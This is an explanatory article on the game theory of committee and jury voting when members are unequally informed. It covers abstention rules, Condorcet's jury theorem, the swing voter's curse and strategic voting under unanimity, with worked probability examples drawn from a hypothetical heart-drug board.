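# Committee votes without abstention when members are unequally informed

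## What does it mean to vote without abstention, and to know less than a colleague?

Some committees require every member to vote for or against a proposal, even members who cannot tell whether it is a good one. For example, a board of five might have to approve or refuse a trial of a new heart drug. One member is a cardiologist and can judge the safety data. The other four are a lawyer, a chaplain, a hospital manager and a member of the public. Each has read the file and formed an opinion, but none of them is very confident in it. All five votes count equally. If the cardiologist votes no and three of the others vote yes, the trial goes ahead.

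That may or may not be a bad way to decide. Cardiologists make mistakes, and several weak opinions together can be worth more than one strong one. How much more depends on the numbers involved and on what the four would have done if the rules had let them abstain.

Forced voting requires every member present to vote for one of the options. It removes the neutral option, which leaves the result the same as if the member were absent.

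### When "abstain" is not neutral

A ballot that lets members abstain does not always give them a neutral option, because the effect of abstaining depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten members are present, and five vote yes, three vote no and two abstain. Under a votes-cast rule, abstentions are not counted and a proposal passes if yes votes outnumber no votes, so this one passes. Under a members-present rule, a proposal passes only if more than half of those present vote yes. This one needs six yes votes and fails, so the two abstentions have the same effect as no votes.

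Both rules are in ordinary use. Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a digest of an American manual of meeting procedure, treats the votes-cast rule as the usual one, but says an abstention has the same effect as a no wherever a body's rules explicitly require a majority of the members present or of the entire membership. (The manual only supplies defaults, which a law or a society's bylaws can override.) An article in National Parliamentarian, a magazine on meeting procedure, notes that counting those present therefore "prevents a member from taking a neutral position by abstaining".

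Here is what the two undecided members can bring about under each rule, if the other eight split five to three in favour.

| The two undecided members | Votes-cast rule | Members-present rule |
|---|---|---|
| both vote yes | 7 to 3, passes | 7 of 10, passes |
| both vote no | 5 to 5, fails | 5 of 10, fails |
| stay and abstain | 5 to 3, passes | 5 of 10, fails |
| leave the room | 5 to 3, passes | 5 of 8, passes |

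The last row is a little absurd because a member who wants to have no influence under the members-present rule has to leave the room. Staying without voting counts against the proposal. Leaving works only if enough members remain for a quorum, the minimum attendance required to do business. Where the rule requires a majority of the entire membership, being absent also has the same effect as voting no.

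The members-present rule is not forced voting, since nobody has to mark yes or no. But a member who stays can affect the result in only two ways, because abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The analysis of forced voting therefore carries over, except that a member may abstain in good faith, believing this to be neutral, and cause the proposal to fail.

### Other reasons for a missing vote

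The theory of abstention is about a member who is present, has the right to vote and has no stake in the outcome, but does not know enough. The written rules of each medical ethics committee or organ allocation board determine what such a member may do there. Three other cases can look identical to this one in the minutes, so it helps to keep them separate.

Recusal is withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Under Robert's Rules, a member with a direct personal or financial interest that the others do not share should not vote, but nobody can compel that member to refrain. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2024) are stricter when the court considers dismissing one of its own judges. That judge takes no part in the deliberations or the vote, and dismissal requires two thirds of the other elected judges in office. The withdrawal is neutral because the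 judge is excluded from the total used to calculate the threshold as well as from the vote. If a recused member stayed in the room and the chair still counted them as present, their withdrawal would have the same effect as a no vote under a rule that bases the threshold on the number of members present.

Recusal and abstention for lack of knowledge also tend to remove different people. If the cardiologist on the heart-drug board once consulted for the manufacturer, recusal would remove the only member who understands the file, while abstention for lack of knowledge would leave the cardiologist to decide alone.

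Absence is simpler than abstention. A member who stays home or steps out during the vote has no effect on the count, as the parliamentarian David Mezzera points out, unless the committee loses its quorum or its rules measure the result against the whole membership.

A spoiled ballot can have the effect of a no vote, depending on whether a body's rules count it toward the total. Weber State University's *Robert's Rules of Order*, a short guide for meetings, gives the example of 100 members with the right to vote, of whom 15 hand in nothing, 75 cast a valid yes or no and 10 write "maybe". A proposal needs 43 yes votes out of 85 if the ten count as votes cast, and 38 out of 75 if they do not. Robert's Rules mentions the illegible ballot as a rare case of a vote that is neither yes nor no but still counts toward the total, while under an older edition hosted by Clemson University, the chair ignores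 blanks. The European Court of Human Rights excludes both blank and invalid votes in the deciding round when it elects its president.

### The federal criminal jury

Jurors in a United States federal criminal trial may not abstain. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, use such juries as their example of forced voting and contrast them with juries in certain state civil cases that do not require unanimity and let jurors abstain.

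The ban on abstention follows from several rules taken together. Rule 31, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, requires a unanimous verdict. According to the text at Justia, if either side asks after the verdict, the court must question the jurors one by one, so a juror cannot abstain by staying silent. If a juror disagrees with the verdict, the judge can send the jury back to deliberate or declare a mistrial. The rule for federal civil juries, also at Counsel Stack, is more direct: each juror "must participate in the verdict unless excused". Under *Rule 23. Jury or Nonjury Trial*, a juror whom the court excuses for good cause leaves the jury altogether rather than staying on it without voting.

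The verdict must be unanimous even if the prosecution and the defendant agree to accept a split verdict. In 1982 a federal court in New York accepted an 11 to 1 guilty verdict after both sides had consented to this. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Freddy Pachay*, Newman (1983) reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial. Since April 2020 state courts have also had to require unanimity to convict someone of a serious offence, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (SCOTUSblog).

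A juror who could not follow the accounting evidence in a fraud trial might sit next to a retired auditor. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Duty to Deliberate* encourages jurors to change their minds if discussion persuades them, but it also says "do not come to a decision simply because other jurors think it is right". So the juror may learn from the auditor but may not merely copy the auditor's vote. Because the juror cannot abstain either, the two easiest ways of deferring to someone who knows more are both ruled out.

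Unlike most boards, juries must be unanimous, so a single holdout can block either a conviction or an acquittal, and the government may then try the defendant again. Most of the theory concerns boards that decide by majority.

### Signals, accuracy and what members want

To analyze the heart-drug board precisely, game theorists use a simplified model with two options. One option is right, but nobody knows for certain which.

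Each member has a signal, which is private and imperfect evidence about which option is right, such as the cardiologist's reading of the heart-rhythm data or the lawyer's feeling that the file glosses over something. Accuracy is the probability that a signal, a member or a committee points to the right option, so a cardiologist with an accuracy of 0.9 would lean the right way on about 90 files in 100. An expert is a member whose signal is more accurate than a non-expert's. In *Let the Experts Decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2008) write *p* for the expert's accuracy and *q* for the non-expert's, and assume that 1 > *p* ≥ *q* > 0.5, so the expert can be wrong and the non-expert still does better than a coin toss. A non-expert with an accuracy of 0.65 is sometimes called "uninformed" but still has something to contribute, unlike a member at exactly 0.5.

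A single accuracy figure can also be incomplete, because accuracy may depend on which option is right. For example, a safety test might catch nine in ten dangerous drugs but clear only seven in ten safe ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of asymmetry.

Common interest is the assumption that all members would want the same decision if they knew the facts. In the laboratory, Bhattacharya and colleagues create it by paying every member of a group the same sum if the group picks the right colour and nothing if it picks the wrong one. Members with a common interest can still disagree sharply because their signals differ. A board lacks a common interest when one member would refuse any trial on children, however safe, because no fact about the drug could change that member's mind.

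All of this assumes that one option is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that in many social decisions the right answer depends on unknown facts about values as well as about the world, and that some critics doubt whether there are facts about values at all. For example, there is a right answer to whether a drug damages the heart, and there may also be one to whether a one in a thousand chance of damage is acceptable, but the second claim needs more defense.

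Voting one's signal means voting for the option that one's own evidence favours, as the chaplain does by voting yes because the file looked sound. A vote is pivotal if it changes the result, given how the others vote. On a nine-member jury that decides by majority, for example, a member's vote is pivotal only when the other eight split four to four. Members who care only about getting the decision right can ignore every case in which their vote is not pivotal. This creates a problem for a non-expert, whose vote may matter most when it cancels an expert's (the swing voter's curse).

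An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no member gains by changing only their own. If all five members of the board vote yes whatever their evidence, no single member can change the result, so even this useless pattern is an equilibrium. The same voting rule can have both a good equilibrium and a terrible one.

### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for letting everybody vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is when its members are fallible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, his theorem applies to a majority vote between two options. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. In terms of signals, each member receives an independent signal,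 all equally accurate and right more than half the time, and votes according to it. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

For *n* members with accuracy *p*, the accuracy of the majority is the sum, over every number *k* of correct votes from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

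where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members are right. Take five members with accuracy 0.8. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205. For exactly four it is 0.410, and for all five 0.328. Together these come to 0.942. One such member deciding alone would err one time in five, and the five together err about one time in seventeen.

The gain is smaller when the members are weaker. Five members with accuracy 0.6 reach only 0.683.

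Each assumption can fail. A secret ballot does not ensure that votes are independent, because members who never speak to one another can still be misled by the same witness report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes and notes that they usually push votes in the same direction, so if one member errs, another is more likely to err too. Even members with a common interest may not vote according to their signals, since a member who considers when a vote is pivotal may have reason to vote differently.

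Of the assumptions in Condorcet's theorem, equal accuracy is the one that clearly fails for the heart-drug board. The encyclopedia treats differing competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. A new member with a weak signal lowers the members' average accuracy but also helps outvote other people's mistakes, and either effect can be larger. The theorem as it stands therefore can't establish whether adding the other four votes improves on the cardiologist's judgment alone.

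### Less than a colleague, or less than the applicant

So far, knowing less has meant knowing less than someone else on the committee. Morton and Tyran give the example of a city council voting on a new sewage plant. Some councillors understand the question better because of their line of business or the subcommittee they sit on. The rest know who these people are, which matters because members can leave a decision to an expert only if they can identify one, or at least have reason to believe one is there.

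A board can also know less than the applicant, the party whose case it judges. The applicant may be a researcher, a hospital, a drug maker or an AI developer. The maker of the heart drug ran the earlier studies, holds the raw data and wrote the file. Even if all five board members were equally skilled cardiologists, the company would still know more about the drug than any of them.

People often use "information asymmetry" both for gaps in knowledge between board members and for an applicant's advantage over the whole board, but the option to abstain affects the two very differently. When a non-expert abstains, weight shifts to a colleague with a better signal. Abstention can't offset the applicant's advantage this way, because nobody on the board has the applicant's information. Adding members may not help either. Suppose five members all rely on one report from the applicant, the report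 points the right way with probability 0.8, and everyone reads it alike. They will all vote the same way and be right with probability 0.8. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote would be right with probability 0.942 if each member instead had an independent piece of evidence of the same quality.

On many real boards, some members know more than others, and the applicant knows more than any of them. The cardiologist knows more than the lawyer and the chaplain, but less than the company that is applying. If the other four members were allowed to abstain and did, the decision would rest with the cardiologist, whose information came from the company's file.

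## Why might a less informed member do better not to vote?

Suppose the lawyer on the heart-drug board has read the file and leans towards yes. She is more likely to be right than wrong, and voting takes her no extra effort because she is already in the room. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a vote like hers can still do harm, so she may do better to abstain.

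"The Swing Voter's Curse" begins with a puzzle about public elections. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only about 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain why nearly a million people left that question blank, because they were already there. Fatigue can't explain it either, because the amendment came first on the ballot.

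### Why being pivotal is bad news

To a member who wants the right decision, a vote matters only when it can change the result, and when it can do so depends on how the others vote. If some of the others are well informed, the right option is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind among their votes. A mistaken vote therefore has more chances to change the result than a correct one.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with voters choosing between the status quo and a new policy. Everyone prefers the new policy if its cost is low and the status quo if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The others know only that the cost has a 90% chance of being high.

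Given those odds, the uninformed voters might all back the status quo. One of their votes can then be pivotal only if some others have voted for the new policy, and only informed voters would do that, when they know that the cost is low. So the uninformed votes matter only when they are wrong. The same is true if the uninformed voters all switch to the new policy, because their votes then matter only when informed voters have opposed it as too expensive.

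If all the other uninformed members abstain, an uninformed member who votes can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by voting against that person. This turns a correct decision into a tie. Abstaining is therefore better, even for someone who is 90% sure that the status quo is the right choice.

The idea of the swing voter's curse comes from auctions. If several companies each bid their own estimate of what an oil lease is worth, the company with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably paid too much (the "winner's curse"). Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimates, much as an uninformed voter can allow for the swing voter's curse by abstaining.

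In the general version of the model, an uninformed voter who is torn between the two options strictly prefers abstaining to voting for either. Bahar Leventoglu found an error in the published proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*. But Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) point out in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* that an uninformed voter who leans one way may still want to vote in a small group, because the group may have no informed voter to defer to.

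### One expert and two non-experts

Unlike the uninformed voters in that example, the lawyer has some evidence of her own, which makes it harder to say what she should do. Morton and Tyran work through a case with three voters, who here can be the cardiologist, the lawyer and the chaplain. The cardiologist's accuracy is *p*, and the other two each have accuracy *q*. Yes and no are equally likely to be right before anyone looks at the evidence, the signals are independent, and a coin toss settles any tie.

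If all three vote their signals, the majority can be right in two ways. Both non-experts may be right, which has probability *q*², and then it doesn't matter what the cardiologist thinks. Or the cardiologist and exactly one non-expert may be right, which has probability 2*pq*(1 − *q*). The accuracy of the group is therefore

2*pq*(1 − *q*) + *q*².

If the lawyer and the chaplain both abstain, it is simply *p*.

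With *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.65, the group's accuracy is 0.83 if everyone votes and 0.90 if only the cardiologist does. But with *p* = 0.83 and *q* = 0.79, it is 0.90 if everyone votes and 0.83 if only the cardiologist does.

The difference comes entirely from the files on which the lawyer and the chaplain both disagree with the cardiologist. On every other file, the cardiologist's side wins anyway. In the first case, the two non-experts correct a mistake by the cardiologist on about 42 of 1,000 files and overrule a sound judgment on about 110. In the second, they correct about 106 mistakes and overrule about 37 sound judgments.

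This also gives the condition that divides the two cases. All three should vote if the non-experts are more likely to correct the expert than to overrule the expert wrongly, which means that

*q*²(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *q*)².

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)² gives

(*q*/(1 − *q*))² > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left-hand side is the odds that a non-expert is right, squared because the two non-experts have to agree. The right-hand side is the odds that the expert is right. In the first case, the left side is about 3.4 and the right side is 9, so the non-experts should abstain. In the second case, the left side is about 14.2 and the right side is about 4.9, so they should vote.

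If the expert is good, the other members must be fairly accurate for their votes to help. When the cardiologist is right 90% of the time, the lawyer and the chaplain must each be right more than 75% of the time for their two votes to improve the decision. But if all three members are equally accurate, the two extra votes always improve it, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

Whether the least informed member should abstain also depends on how many experts there are. Suppose a second cardiologist replaces the chaplain. If both cardiologists vote, the lawyer's vote decides the outcome only when they disagree, and without it a coin toss would break the tie. She should therefore vote if she is more likely to be right than a coin toss, however much more the cardiologists know. With *p* = 0.83 and *q* = 0.79, her vote raises the group's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.91.

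### Why the non-experts have to guess

Members who each do the sensible thing may not end up with the better of the two patterns, because each pattern is an equilibrium in both of Morton and Tyran's numerical cases. The reason is easiest to see when only one of the two non-experts votes.

| Who votes | *p* = 0.90, *q* = 0.65 | *p* = 0.83, *q* = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| the expert alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
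| the expert and one non-expert | 0.775 | 0.81 |
| all three | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With two voters, the group's accuracy is the average of *p* and *q*, because the coin decides whenever they disagree. (Accuracy is the same if a tie defeats the proposal instead, as long as yes and no are equally likely to be right.) In both columns this is the worst of the three arrangements. A non-expert therefore makes the decision worse by dropping out alone when all three members are voting, or by joining in alone when only the expert is voting. In either case, no member gains by changing only their own behaviour.

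Considering when the lawyer's vote is pivotal leads to the same result. If the chaplain votes, her vote matters when he and the cardiologist disagree. She learns nothing from the split, because she doesn't know who is on which side and they are equally likely to disagree whichever option is right. If she votes, she is right with probability *q*, which is better than a coin toss. If the chaplain abstains, her vote matters only when it cancels the cardiologist's. Voting then produces a coin toss, while abstaining leaves the decision to the cardiologist, who is right about 83% of the time when they disagree in the first case and about 56% in the second. Abstaining is therefore better in both cases, though only slightly in the second.

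The lawyer's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the chaplain to do, and his depends on what he expects from her. In the first case, where both should abstain, if the lawyer knows the theory and abstains but the chaplain votes, the group's accuracy falls to 0.775. That is lower than if she had never heard of the swing voter's curse and had voted too. Both would like to coordinate, but they can't work out which pattern the other has in mind by thinking harder about the drug.

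### When members have many different levels of knowledge

On most boards, knowledge varies by degree rather than splitting between one cardiologist and several people who know equally little. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models this by letting a voter's accuracy take any value from 0.5 (no useful evidence) to 1 (infallible), with almost all voters strictly in between. Each voter knows their own accuracy and how accuracy varies across the electorate, but not how accurate any particular other voter is.

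In equilibrium, voters whose accuracy is above a cutoff vote their signals, and those below it abstain, even though they too favour one of the options. The cutoff rises as the electorate grows, since a larger electorate is more likely to contain plenty of people who know more, but it levels off well before only near-perfect voters are left. If accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cutoff never goes above about 0.71, and 59% of a large electorate votes. Average accuracy is 0.75, so some of the people who should vote know less than average. If high accuracy is rarer, the cutoff is about 0.64 and turnout is 52%. In McMurray's example of an electorate whose best member is right only 51% of the time, 56% still vote.

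The cutoff in a large electorate follows a rule that looks familiar. If *T* is the cutoff and *A* is the average accuracy of the people who vote, then

(*T*/(1 − *T*))² = *A*/(1 − *A*).

This has the same form as the dividing condition for the three-member board, with the average voter in place of the expert. Two voters at the cutoff who agree together provide as much evidence as one average voter.

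The cutoff is lower in small electorates because a poorly informed voter can't rule out that the others are even less informed. This suggests that members of small boards should be slower to abstain than voters in a national election.

McMurray also proves that the best cutoff for the group is an equilibrium, and that some people always abstain under it. The decision would be worse if people above the cutoff abstained or if people below it voted. Even a weak signal carries some information, but every ballot counts the same, so a weakly informed voter who abstains shifts weight to better informed ones. This would be unnecessary if the rules could weight each vote by its accuracy.

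A member with a common interest who finds it unnatural to think about pivotal votes can instead ask which members ought to vote for the good of the group, and act on the answer. McMurray points out that this leads to the same behaviour as the strategic calculation. It doesn't remove the lawyer's difficulty, though, because the answer is useful to her only if the chaplain acts on it too.

McMurray's model has a random number of voters, which suits an election better than a board whose members can see who is in the room. Mengel and Rivas (2015), in *Common value elections with private information and informative priors*, fix the number of voters and add a report that everyone has read, as most boards have. In their example, a company's executives must choose between two foreign markets, and the report favours one of them. In one type of equilibrium, all the executives whose own evidence agrees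 with the report vote for that market. Those whose evidence favours the other market vote for it if their evidence is strong, abstain if it is middling, and vote with the report if it is weak.

A less informed member may also vote against his own evidence, rather than voting honestly or abstaining. If the heart-drug file comes with a favourable summary, the chaplain might reasonably vote yes even though his own reading made him uneasy. Mengel and Rivas find that small groups can have several equilibria here too, so they may fail to coordinate on the best one. In large electorates, the share of people who vote against their own evidence tends to zero.

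### When an uninformed member should vote after all

So far every member has wanted the right decision, but some members may be partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. On the heart-drug board, for example, two of the five members might approve every trial that comes before them. The cardiologist will vote on the evidence, and the lawyer and the chaplain have no idea whether the drug is safe.

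If the lawyer and the chaplain both abstain, the trial always goes ahead, because the cardiologist can't outvote the two partisans. If they both vote no, their votes cancel the partisans' votes and the cardiologist's vote decides. They should therefore vote no even though they have no evidence against the drug, and even if they think it is probably safe, provided they trust the cardiologist's judgment more than their own guess.

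Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that the same thing happens in large elections. Some uninformed voters who want the right outcome vote to offset the larger partisan group's lead, and the rest abstain. In their numerical example, 36% of the electorate always votes for the status quo, 28% always votes for the alternative, and 36% are independents who want whichever option is right. One in ten independents knows which it is, so uninformed independents make up about 32% of the electorate. Of that 32%, 8% vote for the alternative, which closes the gap between the partisans, and the other 24% abstain. If the gap were larger than the uninformed independents' share of the electorate, all of them would vote.

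Battaglini and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for a committee-sized group, which they also used to test the theory in the laboratory. The group has seven independents, each with a one in four chance of knowing the right answer, and some partisans who always vote for option A. Both options are equally likely to be right. With no partisans, the uninformed independents all abstain. With two partisans, each uninformed independent votes for option B with probability 0.36, and with four partisans, with probability 0.76. If option A instead has a 5 in 9 chance of being right, these probabilities fall only to 0.33 and 0.73, so uninformed independents often vote for the option they think is less likely to be right.

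This would be hard to interpret from the ballots alone. The lawyer might have voted no because she saw a problem in the file, or because she knew that two of her colleagues never vote no.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for abstaining depends on the members having a common interest. The lawyer gains by leaving the decision to the cardiologist only if the cardiologist would use the extra knowledge as the lawyer would wish. If the cardiologist cares more about advancing research than about the risk to patients, the cardiologist's greater knowledge of the drug doesn't give the lawyer a good reason to abstain.

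Some voters still abstain, though fewer, in an extension of McMurray's model where members' preferences are positively correlated but not identical. The outcome can be much worse if interests are directly opposed, so that the facts that would make one group want a policy would make the other reject it. Kim and Fey (2005) find that one group can still suffer from the swing voter's curse in this case. In some equilibria, the option that only a minority wants almost surely wins in one state of the world, and as many as two thirds of the voters can be unhappy with the result.

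The models also differ in what members know about each other. In Morton and Tyran's model, everybody knows how accurate every member is. Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume only that uninformed voters know the chance that any other voter is informed. In McMurray's model, voters need just some idea, even an uncertain one, of how they compare with the rest. If voters overrate their own accuracy, more of them vote.

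A member can have reason to abstain without knowing who the expert is, but does need a fair idea of their own competence. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) attributes the problem to what voters believe about their competence, and doubts that it would help if they thought their votes were more likely to be pivotal.

A small board also needs to know how accurate its expert is. Suppose the lawyer and the chaplain are each right 65% of the time and abstain because they believe the cardiologist is right 90% of the time. If the cardiologist is really right only 70% of the time, perhaps because the drug's main danger is to the liver, the board is right 70% of the time instead of the 74% it would have achieved with all three voting. With non-experts this accurate, deferring to the cardiologist improves the board's accuracy only if the cardiologist is right more than about 78% of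 the time.

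## What happens to the decision when every member must vote?

Under forced voting, the lawyer on the heart-drug board can't abstain and leave the decision to the cardiologist. She has to vote yes or no, and the effect on the decision depends on how she chooses.

### Votes with no evidence behind them

Suppose the cardiologist has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other two members have learned nothing from the file, so each votes by tossing a coin. Half the time their votes cancel out and the cardiologist's vote decides. The other half of the time they vote the same way and form a majority, which is as likely to be wrong as right. The board's accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. It would be 0.90 if the two could abstain and did.

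With 2*m* random voters, the expert decides only when they split exactly evenly, which has probability C(2*m*, *m*)/4^*m*. If the expert's accuracy is *p*, the accuracy of the board is

1/2 + (*p* − 1/2) × C(2*m*, *m*)/4^*m*.

| Members voting at random | Chance that they split evenly | Accuracy of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

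The first two random voters do most of the damage. A hundred of them would bring the board down to 0.53.

The two uninformed members can avoid this loss without learning anything more if they agree beforehand that one will vote yes and the other no. Their votes then always cancel, and the board's accuracy returns to 0.90. This works for any even number of uninformed members, but with three, one vote is left over and accuracy is 0.70 again. The arrangement also requires the uninformed members to admit to one another that they are uninformed, and one of them must go on record against a trial about which he has no opinion.

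The result is much worse if the uninformed members all lean the same way. Suppose the other four members of the heart-drug board would each vote yes to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. The trial then goes ahead whatever the cardiologist thinks, and if approval and refusal are equally likely to be right, the board is right half the time. None of the four can change this by switching to no, because the other three yes votes are still a majority of five. On a board of three, either of the two uninformed members could restore the cardiologist's influence by switching. A weaker lean also lowers accuracy. If each of the four votes yes with probability 0.8, the board's accuracy is 0.56, against 0.65 if they toss fair coins.

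A board that approves every application can look accurate if most of them deserve approval. When 80% of trials are safe, the board is right 80% of the time, but it never stops a dangerous one.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Forced voting can also change how members who have evidence vote, even if all are equally competent. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that voting according to one's own signal, as Condorcet assumed members would, need not be an equilibrium even among members with a common interest.

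Krishna and Morgan (2009), in *Voluntary Voting*, give a three-voter example that fits a board checking a drug for a hidden flaw. If the drug is safe, no member finds anything wrong with it. If it is dangerous, each member has a better than even chance of spotting the flaw. A member who has found nothing leans towards voting yes. But if the other two vote according to what they found, her vote decides the outcome only when they disagree. One of them must then have found the flaw, so the drug is certainly dangerous and she should vote no.

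The same thing can happen when no signal is conclusive. The experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues has two equally likely states, Red and Blue. Signals are right 90% of the time in Red and 60% of the time in Blue. A red signal therefore appears 90% of the time in Red and 40% of the time in Blue, so a member who sees one can conclude that Red is about 69% likely (0.9/1.3).

Now suppose there are three members and the other two vote their signals. The member's vote is pivotal only if those two are split. In Red this happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and in Blue 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, because signals are more mixed in Blue. Putting this together with the member's own red signal gives

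- for Red, 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162
- for Blue, 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192

So when the vote matters, Red is only 0.162/0.354, or about 46%, likely. The member does better to vote Blue.

If every member with a red signal did this, everyone would vote Blue and the signals would be useless. In equilibrium, members with a blue signal always vote Blue and members with a red signal vote Blue only some of the time. On a board of three with these accuracies, they do so about 2% of the time. On a board of five it is 10%, and as the board grows it approaches 23%. (Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the prediction with groups of nine.)

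This strategic voting makes the board slightly more accurate. A five-member board's accuracy is 0.837 if all members vote their signals and 0.849 in the equilibrium. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, gives the general reason. When members have a common interest, a pattern of voting that is best for the group is also an equilibrium, because no member could gain by departing from it. Strategic members can therefore do at least as well as members who vote their signals.

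In the Red and Blue example, a simple majority counts blue and red signals equally, even though a blue signal makes the Blue state 86% likely and a red signal makes the Red state only 69% likely. Members with red signals sometimes vote Blue, which is a partial and clumsy correction.

### What a right to abstain changes

Abstaining is a better correction. In Krishna and Morgan's model, when members can abstain, everyone who votes follows their signal. If voting costs nothing and the group is large enough, all members with the stronger kind of signal vote, and some with the weaker kind abstain.

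When members can abstain in the Red and Blue example, everyone with a blue signal votes, while some members with a red signal abstain. A tied vote therefore tends to come from a committee with more red signals than blue ones, so a tie is weaker evidence against Red than when everyone must vote. A member with a red signal who votes can then safely vote Red.

Casting slightly fewer Red votes improves decisions, even though it discards evidence. Krishna and Morgan explain that a vote can help on average and still do harm in the cases where it changes the result. Those are the cases where the count is close, and with signals like these, close counts are more common when Blue is correct. Slightly fewer Red votes therefore prevent more mistakes when Blue is correct than they cause when Red is correct. This holds even though all the members are equally well informed, so a panel of five equally good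 cardiologists might also want the right to abstain.

Krishna and Morgan calculate that abstention modestly raises the chance of a correct decision, by about 3% in committees of 5 to 15 when signals are right 90% and 60% of the time. Their committees vary randomly in size around an average, while the figures below are for boards of exactly three and five members.

| | Three members | Five members |
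|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, all vote their signals | 0.810 | 0.837 |
| Simple majority, forced voting, equilibrium | 0.811 | 0.849 |
| Simple majority, abstention allowed, best symmetric equilibrium | 0.813 | 0.867 |
| Forced voting, Red needs 3 of 3 or 4 of 5 votes | 0.833 | 0.916 |

Changing the required majority helps more than allowing abstention. One blue signal here outweighs two red signals but not three, so the evidence favours Red if four of the five signals are red, but Blue if only three are. If Red needs four votes to win, the committee therefore always chooses the option the evidence favours, and members have no reason to vote against their signals. No rule could do better with the same five signals. Krishna and Morgan cite a similar finding by Costinot and Kartik, who show that a single voting rule makes good use of the members' evidence whether or not they vote strategically.

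So forced voting does no harm in this example if the required majority suits the evidence. But a board has to set its rule in advance, and the right majority depends on how reliable each kind of evidence is. That reliability could easily differ between a heart drug and a surgical device.

Krishna and Morgan's result also assumes that members have a common interest, that their signals are independent and come from the same distribution, and that a coin toss settles ties. No member is an expert with a better signal than everyone else on the same question. Members receive their signals without effort, so the model leaves out whether a duty to vote would make them study harder. An abstention must not favor either side, so the result doesn't cover bodies with a members-present rule, such as the university promotion committees that Krishna and Morgan mention.

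The random size of the committee matters too. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that with a fixed, odd number of members, the forced-voting equilibrium survives when members are free to abstain. If everyone else votes, the number of other votes is even, so a member's vote matters only when those votes are tied. If she abstains, a coin toss then decides the result. For a member who is indifferent between voting Red and voting Blue, the coin toss is as good as either vote, so she has no reason to abstain. Even a small cost of voting removes this equilibrium for the accuracies in their experiment. Without a voting cost, a board that gains the right to abstain might keep voting as before.

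Members of a small board who have all read the same report sometimes vote against their signals even when they can abstain, as in Mengel and Rivas's example of the two foreign markets.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

A red or blue signal only crudely represents a member's opinion of a long file. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) allows evidence to vary in strength along a scale. Jurors must vote to convict or acquit, and in equilibrium each votes to convict if their evidence of guilt is stronger than a common cutoff. Mengel and Rivas report that Meirowitz reached the same kind of result in 2002. A juror just above the cutoff casts the same vote as one who is almost certain of guilt, though the two might behave differently if they could abstain.

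Where the cutoff lies depends on the number of votes needed. Suppose conviction takes *k* votes out of *n*. A juror exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, which requires

*a*^(*k* − 1) × *b*^(*n* − *k*) × *c* = *ρ*.

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are each the likelihood of an event if the defendant is innocent, divided by its likelihood if the defendant is guilty. The event is another juror voting to convict for *a* (which is below 1), another juror voting to acquit for *b* (which is above 1), and evidence falling exactly at the cutoff for *c*. *ρ* is the harm of acquitting a guilty defendant relative to that of convicting an innocent one, multiplied by the prior odds of guilt.

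When *k* goes up, the left side contains more factors below 1 and fewer above 1, so the cutoff must fall or stay the same to restore the balance. A juror whose vote decides the case under a demanding rule knows that many others have voted to convict, so she is willing to convict on weaker evidence. This partly undoes the protection the rule was supposed to give.

### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

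In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied this argument to the extreme case, where a conviction needs every vote. A juror's vote can then matter only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence might therefore vote to convict as well, reasoning that eleven other people can't all have misread the evidence, even though those eleven may be reasoning in the same way.

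In one example, twelve jurors each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty, and the jurors want to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The jury acquits unless the required number of jurors vote to convict.

| | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all vote their signals | about 1 in 240 million | 93% |
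| Unanimity, equilibrium | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven of twelve, equilibrium | 0.4% | 1.9% |
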